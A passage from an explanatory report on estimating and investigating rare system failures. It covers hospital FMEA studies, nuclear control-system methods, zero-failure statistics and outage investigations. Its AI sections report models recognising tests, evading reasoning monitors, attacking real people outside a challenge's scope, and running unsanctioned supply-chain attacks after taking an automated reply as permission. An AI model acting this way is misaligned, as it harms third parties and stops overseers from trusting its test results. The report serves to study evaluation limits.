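- **Construct validity.** The researchers examined the arithmetic of the risk priority number and judged it invalid.

The teams foresaw 59% of recorded incidents, close to the radiotherapy group's 61%, though two small studies can't establish a general rate. More surprisingly, they missed omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, even though it takes no specialist knowledge to realise that a patient might not get a drug. An analyst using STPA would have had to consider omitted doses, because the method requires asking what happens if each command is not given.

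Multiplying the scores has no clear meaning, because they only put failures in order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose one failure scores 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detectability, and another scores 8, 3 and 8. Both have a risk priority number of 192. Adding one point of severity raises the first to 256 but the second only to 216. A hospital that ranks its repairs by these numbers may therefore repair the wrong thing first. The same problem makes the radiotherapy ranking less reliable, but it does not affect the finding about severity alone.

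Potts and colleagues compared a healthcare version of FMEA with the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), a quicker method in which a facilitator asks what would happen if each step went wrong. They applied both to a London service where pharmacists monitor patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. A different group of three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer used each method. The same facilitators ran both workshops on one day, and both groups worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks.

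| | SWIFT | Healthcare FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Risks identified | 61 | 72 |
| Fully matched by the other method | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched | 11 | 14 |
| Not matched | 33 | 42 |

The FMEA group gave the highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to pursue, and the SWIFT group had fully identified none of those 12. Yet nine of the ten participants thought that their workshop had found the most serious hazards. Potts and colleagues estimated a total of about 190 risks in their own capture-recapture analysis, which counted each partial match as half. Counted the same way, the two groups' lists contained about 110 distinct risks, so by this estimate both groups missed about 80.

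These numbers depend on what counts as a match. When two of the researchers first compared the lists separately, they agreed only moderately, so they added a category for partial matches. The groups were also small and short of time, and nobody repeated either method with a second group, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people using it.

Its clearest lesson is that an analysis can miss problems outside its scope. Earlier investigations of incidents at the service had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a key problem, but neither workshop paid it much attention. The shared diagram covered only tasks under the service's own control. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it did not fit the procedure. Similarly, if the diagram of the dosing system starts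 when the agent reads the weight, the analysts may never discuss the clerk who typed it.

### What a prediction without an incident shows

Incident records may be incomplete, so an FMEA prediction without a matching incident is not necessarily wrong. The antibiotic study supports this. The teams expected most of the failures they predicted to happen at least once a month. One monthly failure would produce 36 reports in three years if staff reported every case, but the database held only 22 relevant reports for all failures combined. Either the teams greatly overestimated the frequencies or staff reported few of the failures, and the database can't show which.

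Severity scores are hard to compare for a similar reason. Staff reported no harm or minor harm in every incident, while the teams scored most of the corresponding failures between 5 and 7 out of 10. Shebl and colleagues suggest that staff who reported an incident had seen what happened to the patient, whereas the teams may have imagined the worst.

A predicted failure may also be real but rare. A failure that happens on average once in 20 years has about a 12% chance of appearing in a log that covers two and a half years. The 43 unmatched predictions in the radiotherapy study may therefore include rare failures, unreported failures, failures that existing safeguards prevent, and failures that could never happen.

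The incompleteness of the incident log does not excuse the radiotherapy group for failing to list 13 near misses, because those events did occur. The group may also have missed other failures that were never logged. An analyst also can't use the log's gaps to defend every prediction that has no matching incident, because then no prediction could ever count as wrong. Sometimes a test can show whether a prediction is right without waiting for an incident, as with the wrong weight in a test record.

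### Six methods on nuclear control systems

Researchers can avoid relying on an incomplete log by starting from an event whose cause is known and asking which methods would have revealed it. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), whose members include power companies, did this with six methods, including two forms of FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and STPA. Its engineers presented the results to a committee that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The transcript, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), covers two real events.

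In one case, operators tested a turbine-driven pump that supplies cooling water to a reactor in an emergency. When they pressed the start button, the system shut itself down. A leaking steam valve had left the turbine turning at about 700 revolutions per minute, and the control room had no display of turbine speed. The control software was designed to cut off the steam if the turbine reached 1,000 revolutions per minute before a signal confirmed that someone wanted it to run. The signal always arrived first when the turbine started from a standstill, but this time the turbine was already turning and reached the limit before the signal arrived. The software and its safeguard worked as designed, but together they disabled the pump.

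EPRI's Bruce Geddes gave two MIT researchers, John Thomas and Blandine Antoine, a diagram of the system without telling them what had happened. They applied STPA and within about three days returned a list of possible causes that included the real one.

In the transcript, Geddes called the STPA exercise a blind test. He said that a component-level FMEA or a fault tree would not have revealed the cause, but he described no blind trial of either. The transcript therefore only partly supports accounts that claim analysts tried several methods blind and only STPA succeeded. The STPA list also contained other possible causes, and without knowing how many, nobody can judge how well it would have directed an engineer's attention. Thomas was already an expert in the method. John Stetkar, a committee member, pointed out that the system was simple and that designers of emergency diesel generators had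 learned 50 years earlier to bypass protective functions of this kind. An engineer with that experience might have found the flaw without STPA.

The other event involved the pumps that circulate cooling water through a plant's condenser. The design had a lot of redundancy, but EPRI's fault tree showed that the failure of certain pairs of control components could stop too many pumps at once. At the real plant, one communication module had failed. While replacing it, technicians dropped a screw, which shorted the circuit board that the failed module shared with a second one. Losing both modules closed valves on two working pumps, and the plant shut down.

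EPRI's component-level FMEA did not include a failure of the shared board, although the engineers who wrote it had about 30 years' experience. The analysis considered failures one at a time and assumed that the standby equipment would work. A HAZOP led by a trained facilitator identified the board as a common cause, but the engineers already knew about the event, so this was not a blind test. Stetkar argued that the omission was partly the analysts' fault, because FMEA allows an analyst to ask what happens if the standby equipment fails too.

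EPRI wanted an analysis as complete as possible for a reasonable amount of work, and concluded that no single method could reliably provide both. Antonescu and Lai (2015), in *Certification of the Minutes of the Meeting of the ACRS Subcommittee*, record the same conclusion from a follow-up meeting, that engineers had to combine several methods. One combination uses a fault tree to find which equipment matters most, then STPA to find how the software could misdirect it. Engineers then add any new hazards to the fault tree. Dennis Bley, another committee member, warned that this would fail if separate specialists each ran their own method and nobody understood the whole plant.

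The *STPA Primer*, like Leveson and Thomas, claims that STPA finds every cause that other techniques find. If so, there would be little reason to combine methods except to calculate probabilities or save effort. One success on a simple system is encouraging but can't establish that claim. A fair test would give several teams per method the same unfamiliar designs and equal time, then count the real causes and false leads they found.

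### Developers' warnings and recorded AI harms

Research on AI has mostly compared broad statements of risk with public incidents. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) draws on 64,116 model cards, the documents that developers publish to describe their models. It compares the risks in these cards with a repository of risks identified by researchers and with harms in the AI Incident Database, and finds gaps in what both developers and researchers anticipate. All of the cards had a section on risks, but together they yielded only 37,401 mentions of a risk, fewer than one per card. Removing duplicates and sorting the rest left 2,863 risks. This much repetition suggests that many developers copy standard warnings or publish variants of the same model, instead of analysing each system afresh.

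*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks companies disclosed in their official filings. It matches each incident with the filing in force on that date and with the next one. The dates matter because a company should not get credit for foreseeing a risk it added only after the incident. But companies write these filings for investors, and a general warning that AI may make mistakes would cover many incidents without helping an engineer prevent any of them. Neither comparison measures how much a careful analysis of one AI system would miss.

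AI incident records are also weaker than a hospital's. All 33 radiotherapy events were near misses, but no widely adopted system collects near misses for AI, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Harms that neither a monitor nor a user notices will not appear in the records. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) acknowledges reporting bias as a key limitation but treats public incidents as reasonable material for testing lists of risks. That is fair for finding omissions from the lists, but not for estimating how common each harm is.

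### Looking up past incidents for a new design

Shebl and colleagues concluded that FMEA teams need sources of information beyond their own experience. Several software tools are now designed to provide such a source by retrieving past incidents that resemble a new AI product. Farsight, for example, compares the text of a developer's prompt with incident reports and displays similar ones. It also lists possible uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit.

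*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that also compares features such as the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. It draws on 2,034 incidents and by default shows the five most relevant to a product. A language model then writes scenarios of how something similar could happen and suggests precautions. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, the tool retrieved a case in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. The same kind of failure could expose a wallet's contents.

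Tang and colleagues tested the rankings against those of a simpler system that matched only the text of the descriptions. A language model, GPT-4o, chose the RiskLens incident in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%), and in 85.3% of comparisons for products from a later period. But GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train RiskLens, which may partly explain these results. The researchers agreed with GPT-4o in 86% of the 50 comparisons they checked, which reduces this concern, although their check was not independent.

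They also asked 21 people with experience of AI to plan a risk assessment before and after using the tool. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures. There was no control group, so the improvement could have come from spending more time on the plan. The evaluation also did not examine whether the retrieved incidents predicted later failures. Researchers could test that by giving the tool only incidents from before a product's launch and checking whether its suggestions match what later went wrong.

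Searching past incident reports would probably have helped the antibiotic teams, since they would have found the omitted doses in their trust's own database. A search can't find a failure that nobody has recorded, so it would not reduce the estimated 28 in the radiotherapy study unless another hospital had reported some of them. It also makes the quality of an analysis harder to measure, because once the analysts have read the incident log, a match between their list and the log no longer shows that they can anticipate failures. A hospital can use past reports and still test the analysis by holding back the most recent year's reports until the analysts have finished.

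## What do trouble-free tests, and then a first failure, show about the risk?

The hospital can also run the dosing system on trial orders before connecting any pump, and have a pharmacist check each approved dose against a fresh weighing of the patient. Suppose the system processes 3,000 orders and approves no harmful dose. A system with the shared weight field would usually pass this trial, though the result might well reassure the staff.

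### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that an order leads to a harmful dose. If orders are independent of one another, the probability that n orders in a row cause no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean trial becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't rule out is the 95% upper bound, which satisfies

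(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), because surgeons might otherwise take a complication rate of zero as proof that an operation is safe. They credited the rule to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983, and advised using it when there are more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed 60 operations without a disaster can rule out only disaster rates above 5%.

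For the hospital, 3,000 clean orders put the upper limit on the rate of harmful doses at 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. The fault tree gave the shared-field design a true rate of 0.00006, about 17 times lower. At that rate, 3,000 orders produce 0.18 harmful doses on average, and the design has an 84% chance of passing the trial. To exclude a rate of 0.00006, the hospital would need about 50,000 clean orders, or three months of its normal work.

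The repaired design, in which the check gets the weight from a scale, has a residual rate of about 0.00001 harmful doses per order. Showing that the rate is no higher than this would take 300,000 orders without a harmful dose. The repaired system would probably fail that trial, because it would cause three harmful doses on average in that many orders and would have only a 5% chance of causing none. For a 90% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be almost 30 times lower than the rate the hospital wants to demonstrate.

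An upper bound is also a poor substitute for a best estimate. If the hospital multiplied the bound of 1 in 1,000 by its 200,000 orders a year, it would expect 200 harmful doses, when the true figure for the flawed design is 12. It might then reject the system in favour of a manual process that harms more patients. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that conservative bounds can backfire in this way when people use them in later decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. If three devices each have 3,000 clean trials, adding their bounds gives 3 in 1,000, but the three rates are very unlikely to all be near their upper limits.

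### Why testing alone can't show very low rates

Some industries require much lower rates than the hospital does. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for critical equipment in civil aircraft. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

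In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to test for a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for ten billion hours on average before failing, so engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

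Butler and Finelli then considered whether engineers could get around the problem by repairing each fault as they find it and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

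Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so testers remove them early and are left with those that rarely cause failures. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Any repair might also introduce a new fault, so engineers cannot assume that failure-free operation before a repair is equally strong evidence about the repaired system.

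Redundancy is another way around the problem. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. As with redundant hardware, the calculated failure rate is very low only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli object that engineers would have to test whether they do. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and conclude that the versions were independent. They would then calculate a joint failure rate of about one in 10 billion hours, which is about a thousandth of the true rate.

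Experiments have found that separately written versions of a program often don't fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even when teams never communicate, their programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A wrong weight is such an input for the dosing agent and its check.

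Testing faster than real time helps only when a system receives inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could test it against the one-in-a-billion requirement in 16 days. An aircraft's flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing them this way saves no time.

The hospital could test much faster with simulated orders. It handles a real order every two or three minutes, but if a simulated order takes one second, it could run 300,000 in three and a half days. Those orders would have to contain wrong weights as often as the real records do, and the test would need to know each patient's true weight. If the test program always generates correct weights in kilograms, the test won't reveal the flaw in the shared-field design, however many orders it runs.

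Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reached a similar conclusion when they revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the number of tests was less of an obstacle. Engineers now had more reason to doubt whether the test setup was realistic and whether its method of judging answers was correct.

### Adding evidence from the design

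If tests alone are not enough, engineers can use Bayesian statistics to combine the results with what they know about the design. They express their initial opinion about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called a prior, and update it as test results arrive.

In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini showed that the confidence an observer can draw from a failure-free test depends heavily on what the observer believed beforehand. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, a failure-free run of any length leaves a 50% chance that the program will fail within the next period of the same length. An observer who concludes, after a thousand hours of testing without a failure, that a program will probably run for a million hours must have been almost as confident of that before the test.

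They doubted that other evidence could justify such a strong belief. Suppose a developer has produced eight systems and all have met their requirements. With no prior knowledge of the developer's success rate, the probability that the next system will succeed is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%. A 10% chance of missing the requirement is still high for a system that must almost never fail. They concluded that combining a good record with a failure-free test increases confidence, but not dramatically.

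The lowest failure rate that anyone can support with evidence depends on the system. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini rejected a common reading of their 1993 paper, that it set a fixed limit for all systems, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They also suggested a better use for design evidence. Code review and mathematical proof provide evidence that a program has no fault at all of a certain kind, rather than that it fails once in a million uses. Littlewood and Strigini call this evidence for a "probability of perfection".

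Conservative Bayesian inference turns this into a calculation. The engineers state only one opinion, the probability θ that the fault is absent. If it is present, the system fails at some unknown rate p. After n clean tests, the probability that the next use fails is

(1 − θ) p (1 − p)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The engineers then use the value of p that gives the highest probability of failure, which is close to 1/n. A very small p means failures are rare, and a large p is implausible after so many trouble-free tests. With θ = 0.5 the probability of failure is at most 0.28/n, and with θ = 0.9 it is at most 0.04/n.

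Engineers might be 90% sure, after reviewing the few lines of code that stop the pump from exceeding a maximum rate, that the code contains no fault. If 3,000 attempts to exceed the maximum all fail, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is at most about 1 in 76,000. The rule of three alone would give a bound of 1 in 1,000, but it bounds the failure rate itself, not the chance of failure averaged over the engineers' uncertainty.

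The 90% figure is the weak point. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false, so there was little basis for choosing a number. The radiotherapy group missed 13 of 33 recorded near misses, which is a reason to choose cautiously.

Clean tests also do little to correct a mistaken prior. Suppose an analyst who has overlooked the shared field is 90% sure that the dosing system never approves a harmful dose, and allows a 10% chance that it does so at a rate of 0.00006 per order. After 3,000 clean orders, the analyst should be 91.5% sure. The change is small because the flawed design was likely to pass anyway. If another engineer then reads the code and finds that both programs query the same field, the analyst can no longer claim that the system is perfect, however many clean orders it processes.

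### What one failure changes

Now suppose the trial of n orders includes one harmful dose. The 95% upper bound is then the highest rate at which a trial would have a 5% chance of producing at most one harmful dose. If x is the expected number of harmful doses at that rate, then e⁻ˣ(1 + x) = 0.05, so x is about 4.7.

| | No failure in n orders | One failure in n orders | For n = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
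| 95% upper bound | 3.0/n | 4.7/n | Rises from 0.0010 to 0.0016 |
| 95% lower bound | 0 | 0.05/n | Rises from 0 to 0.00002 |
| Mean with a Jeffreys prior | 0.5/n | 1.5/n | Rises from 0.0002 to 0.0005 |

After the first failure, the upper bound rises by little more than half, so anyone who was already planning for the highest failure rate compatible with the trouble-free trial needs to adjust only modestly. The lower bound also changes, because the failure rules out a rate of zero.

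The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for someone with little initial knowledge. It in effect adds half a failure to the count, so the first failure triples the estimated mean rate, from 0.5/n to 1.5/n. A uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely at the start, in effect adds a whole failure, so the estimate doubles, from 1/n to 2/n. If the engineers' prior rests on earlier experience equivalent to ten failures, one more failure raises their estimate by only 10%.

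The change is much greater for engineers who relied on a probability of perfection. Their worst-case figure after a clean trial was 0.04/n. One failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero, and if they fall back on the Jeffreys prior their estimate is 1.5/n, almost 40 times as high. So people can disagree about how much a first failure matters because they based their confidence on different evidence, even when they agree on the count. (Whether the hospital should keep using the system is a separate decision, which also depends on the harm and the alternatives.)

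These estimates are all imprecise. One harmful dose in 3,000 orders gives a Jeffreys mean of 0.0005, about eight times the flawed design's true rate.

### What the count leaves out

A count is even weaker evidence of why the failure happened. Suppose the vendor has sold both the shared-field version and the repaired version, and a regulator who can't see the code wants to know which one a hospital is using. The hospital reports one harmful dose in 10,000 orders.

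The shared-field design would cause 0.6 harmful doses on average in 10,000 orders, and the chance of exactly one is 33%. The repaired design would cause 0.1 on average, and the chance of exactly one is 9%. A report of exactly one harmful dose is therefore about 3.6 times as likely with the shared-field design as with the repaired one. If the regulator thought the two designs equally likely before the report, the chance that the hospital has the repaired one is still more than one in five.

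The regulator can learn far more if the hospital recorded the weight used in the check and weighed the patient again afterwards.

| Evidence from 10,000 orders | Chance with shared field | Chance with repaired design | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful dose | 55% | 90% | Repaired, 1.6 to 1 |
| One harmful dose, cause unknown | 33% | 9% | Shared field, 3.6 to 1 |
| One harmful dose, from a wrong weight in the record | 27% | 0.5% | Shared field, about 60 to 1 |
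| One harmful dose, although the weight was right | 5.5% | 9% | Repaired, 1.6 to 1 |

If the weight in the record was wrong, the odds in favour of the shared field rise from 3.6 to 1 to about 60 to 1, because the repaired check catches 99 of every 100 such errors. If the weight was right, the dose must have come from an error by the agent that the check missed. Both versions allow this equally often, and the evidence now slightly favours the repaired one. Two harmful doses with no records would favour the shared field by only 22 to 1, so one well-documented event is stronger evidence here than two that the hospital only counted.

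### Forecasting rare behaviour in AI models

Developers of language models have to judge rare failures from even smaller samples. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. Even if a test of 1,000 queries found no failures, there could still be millions a day in use.

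A language model can answer the same query differently each time. Jones and colleagues tried to get more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model will give a particular harmful answer. They did this by asking repeatedly or by reading the probability from the model's calculations. A query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly pass a single test, but measuring the probability shows that it can still produce the harmful answer, unlike a query with a probability of zero.

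They found that the highest elicitation probabilities in a sample rise in a regular way as the sample grows. Each time the number of queries increases tenfold, −ln p shrinks by a roughly constant factor, where p is the elicitation probability of the riskiest query. They fit this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in a test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

This example uses invented numbers, and two values instead of ten. In a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth riskiest has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 and the riskiest has 0.001. Their values of −ln p are 9.2 and 6.9, a ratio of 0.75. Multiplying 6.9 by 0.75 twice, once for each tenfold increase in queries, gives 3.9 for the riskiest of 100,000 queries, or a probability of about 2%. A developer who had seen no harmful answer in the test could expect one of the 100,000 queries to produce one about once in 50 attempts.

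To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A developer whose forecast is too low may release an unsafe model.

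A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the average error was larger, at about a factor of 50, compared with about 250 for the simpler method. The predictions were closer in a test of misaligned actions, with an average error of 0.05 in the predicted probability. In that test, the researchers gave a model different instructions for its role and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They caution that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do in a more open situation.

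The method assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked this against real use.

It also needs risk to rise gradually from one query to the next. In the dosing system the risk jumps, because orders with the right weight are almost always safe and those with a badly wrong weight almost always lead to an overdose. A thousand orders with correct weights therefore contain no rising trend to extend. Littlewood and Strigini had described this as a general difficulty with software, which tends to fail on particular combinations of events rather than under gradually increasing stress.

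### When a model recognises a test

All of these calculations assume that the system behaves in a test as it would in use. An infusion pump cannot detect whether it is being tested, but an AI agent may find clues. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, described an experiment with the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox (an isolated environment for testing software). AISI reported that, despite the precautions, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

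Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those. Then only the other (1 − r)n tests are informative, and the upper bound rises from 3/n to 3/((1 − r)n). If the model recognises 90% of 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. If testers do not know r, they cannot calculate a bound.

Testers can look for signs in a model's written reasoning that it recognises a test, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI found that its Astra models could evade the monitors that check their reasoning. Testers should therefore treat the share of tests in which a model mentions being tested as a minimum for the share it recognises. Most of OpenAI's evidence came from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so it does not show that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary use.

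A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. It reported that in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Most of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

In a follow-up experiment, AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of what it had done so far and repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. According to The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the edits did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model often justified continuing by wrongly concluding that its targets were simulated, but it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. AISI called this motivated reasoning, meaning that the reasoning was biased towards letting the model continue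 its task.

This finding complicates the correction for r. The formula assumes that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, but here a belief that nothing was real accompanied harmful actions. If such a belief is partly an excuse, testers can't use it to tell which tests a model recognised. A simulated test could then overstate or understate the rate of harmful behaviour in use.

### A measurement made before harm

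After the July incident, AISI tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was not yet public, would attack targets outside the limits of a cybersecurity evaluation it had been asked to complete. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other language models simulated the whole environment, so Astra's actions could not affect real systems. AISI also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, filters meant to block such activity, to measure what the model would attempt without them.

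Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which inserts harmful code into software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval.

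Testers need few runs to find behaviour this common. At a rate of 29.2%, the chance of ten clean runs in a row is about 3%. At 6.3%, it is about 52%, so a ten-run test would miss GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour about half the time. The behaviour never appeared in GPT-5.5's runs, but like the hospital's clean trial, that result gives only an upper bound on the rate.

The 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would do this in public use, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks and most users do not ask for a cybersecurity evaluation. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results, since the model may have acted differently after noticing signs that the environment was not real. AISI said only that it was "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation.

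OpenAI, by contrast, reported that in its own evaluations Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article on a software security company's site, gives figures from one of OpenAI's simulations. Monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, or about 6 in 10,000, compared with 73 for Sol.

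Both rankings can be correct, because a model can improve on the average task and get worse in a rare situation. OpenAI's simulation covered a broad range of tasks, while AISI chose scenarios that resembled incidents in which other models had already exceeded their limits. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a program's reliability always depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. AISI's result is more useful to a developer deciding where to add safeguards, and OpenAI's is more useful to a customer who wants to know how an ordinary task is likely to go.

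AISI's result shows that testers can measure a dangerous tendency in a new model before it has hurt anyone. But they knew what to look for because of the earlier incidents. AISI acknowledged that finding kinds of failure not seen in any previous model was still an open problem.

The measurement also goes out of date quickly. By December 2026 AISI had tested a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a different task, breaking into a well-defended simulated company network, and it succeeded in every completed run (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, 2026). That test measured the model's ability to attack a target it had been given, not its tendency to attack others. Applying September's 29.2% to the newer model means assuming that nothing relevant had changed between the two models, which Littlewood and Strigini would not accept even for a single repair to a conventional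 program.

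## What can an investigation establish after harm?

Unlike testers, who can estimate how often a system will fail, an investigator has to explain one failure that has already happened. Suppose the hospital puts the shared-field system into service, and some months later an 80-kilogram patient collapses during an infusion. His family, the doctors and the vendor all want to know why.

### From preserved evidence to recommendations

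The evidence starts to disappear at once. Staff should set aside the pump and the drug bag, take a blood sample, weigh the patient and copy his record before anyone corrects it. They also need the exact version of the agent, because the vendor may replace it overnight. Sidhu and colleagues also want organisations to keep records of design changes after launch, safeguards, assumptions about risk, and approvals. If a manager believed the check had its own source for the weight when approving it, that would help explain why nobody looked for the flaw.

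Some records are less independent than they look. The check logs the weight it used, which it copied from the shared field. If the agent's log and the check's log both give 176 kilograms, they count as one piece of evidence. Only the scale can show that both are wrong.

The investigator then builds a timeline and has to decide how far back it should go. In November 2026, an outage at Microsoft cut most of its email users off from their mailboxes for almost 24 hours. A timeline starting when the service failed, at 16:20 UTC on 12 November, would show little more than overloaded servers at a busy time of day. Microsoft's final report goes back further, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. About 15 hours before the failure, an automatic switch moved traffic from Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, onto the gateway servers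 that also handled email. In July, engineers had enabled a software change with a hidden defect on those servers.

With a timeline in place, the investigator lists the possible explanations and works out what each one would have left behind. For the patient, the list might look like this:

| Hypothesis | What the investigator should find if it is true |
|---|---|
| Wrong weight in the record | The field held 176, the order suits a 176-kilogram patient, and the pump delivered what the agent ordered |
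| Agent's own error | The field held 80, but the order is too large for 80 kilograms |
| Faulty pump | The order is right, but too little of the drug remains in the bag |
| Interaction with another drug | The order and the delivery are right, and the chart lists a drug that interacts with this one |
| The illness itself | The order, the delivery and the level of the drug in the blood are all normal |

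The most useful records count against several explanations at once. For example, a normal level of the drug in the blood would count against the first three. An investigator who starts from the known flaw and collects only evidence that the weight was wrong may never test the blood.

Microsoft's engineers had to test their hypotheses while the service was down. They did not establish until 19:20 UTC, three hours into the outage, that the number of unavailable servers, not a spike in traffic, was the problem, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). They exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats. Amanda Silver, a vice-president, wrote afterwards that scattered diagnostic data had made it hard to keep a shared record of hypotheses and decisions. Without that record, a team can easily retest an idea a colleague has rejected.

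A repair can also test a suspected cause. Microsoft's servers recovered after engineers reversed the July change, which is evidence that the change caused the failure. But the engineers also took groups of servers out of service and restarted them, and either step could have helped.

Early findings often need correcting. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was unavailable when the outage began. Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* reported that Microsoft first attributed this to an unrelated issue from the previous day. The final report attributed it to the routine installation of a new software version. The main finding still holds, but the correction changes what Microsoft should fix. An unrelated fault may not recur, but Microsoft will install new versions again and may have to avoid doing so near peak demand.

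An investigation ends with recommendations, each of which predicts that some change will prevent future harm. Microsoft plans to divide its gateway capacity into smaller, separate sections and to change how Teams traffic moves after a failure, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). Both measures would limit the damage from defects that nobody has found yet. But an accurate account of the past doesn't guarantee that the remedy will work. After a router problem disrupted US air traffic control in 2009, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced procedures to make system changes safer. In December 2026, after another router problem, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress that he did not think the procedures had been effective, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground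 stop*.

### Where the search for causes stops

Investigators need some idea of how accidents happen before they can decide which records matter. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight Swedish investigation manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), and argued that the accident model behind a manual shapes what its users look for and therefore what they find. Three common models would lead to different recommendations for the same overdose:

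| Accident model | What the investigator looks for | Finding | Likely recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chain of events | The step that started the chain | A clerk typed pounds instead of kilograms | Retrain the clerk |
| A series of barriers with holes | The defences that let the error through | The check and the nurse both missed the overdose | Add another check |
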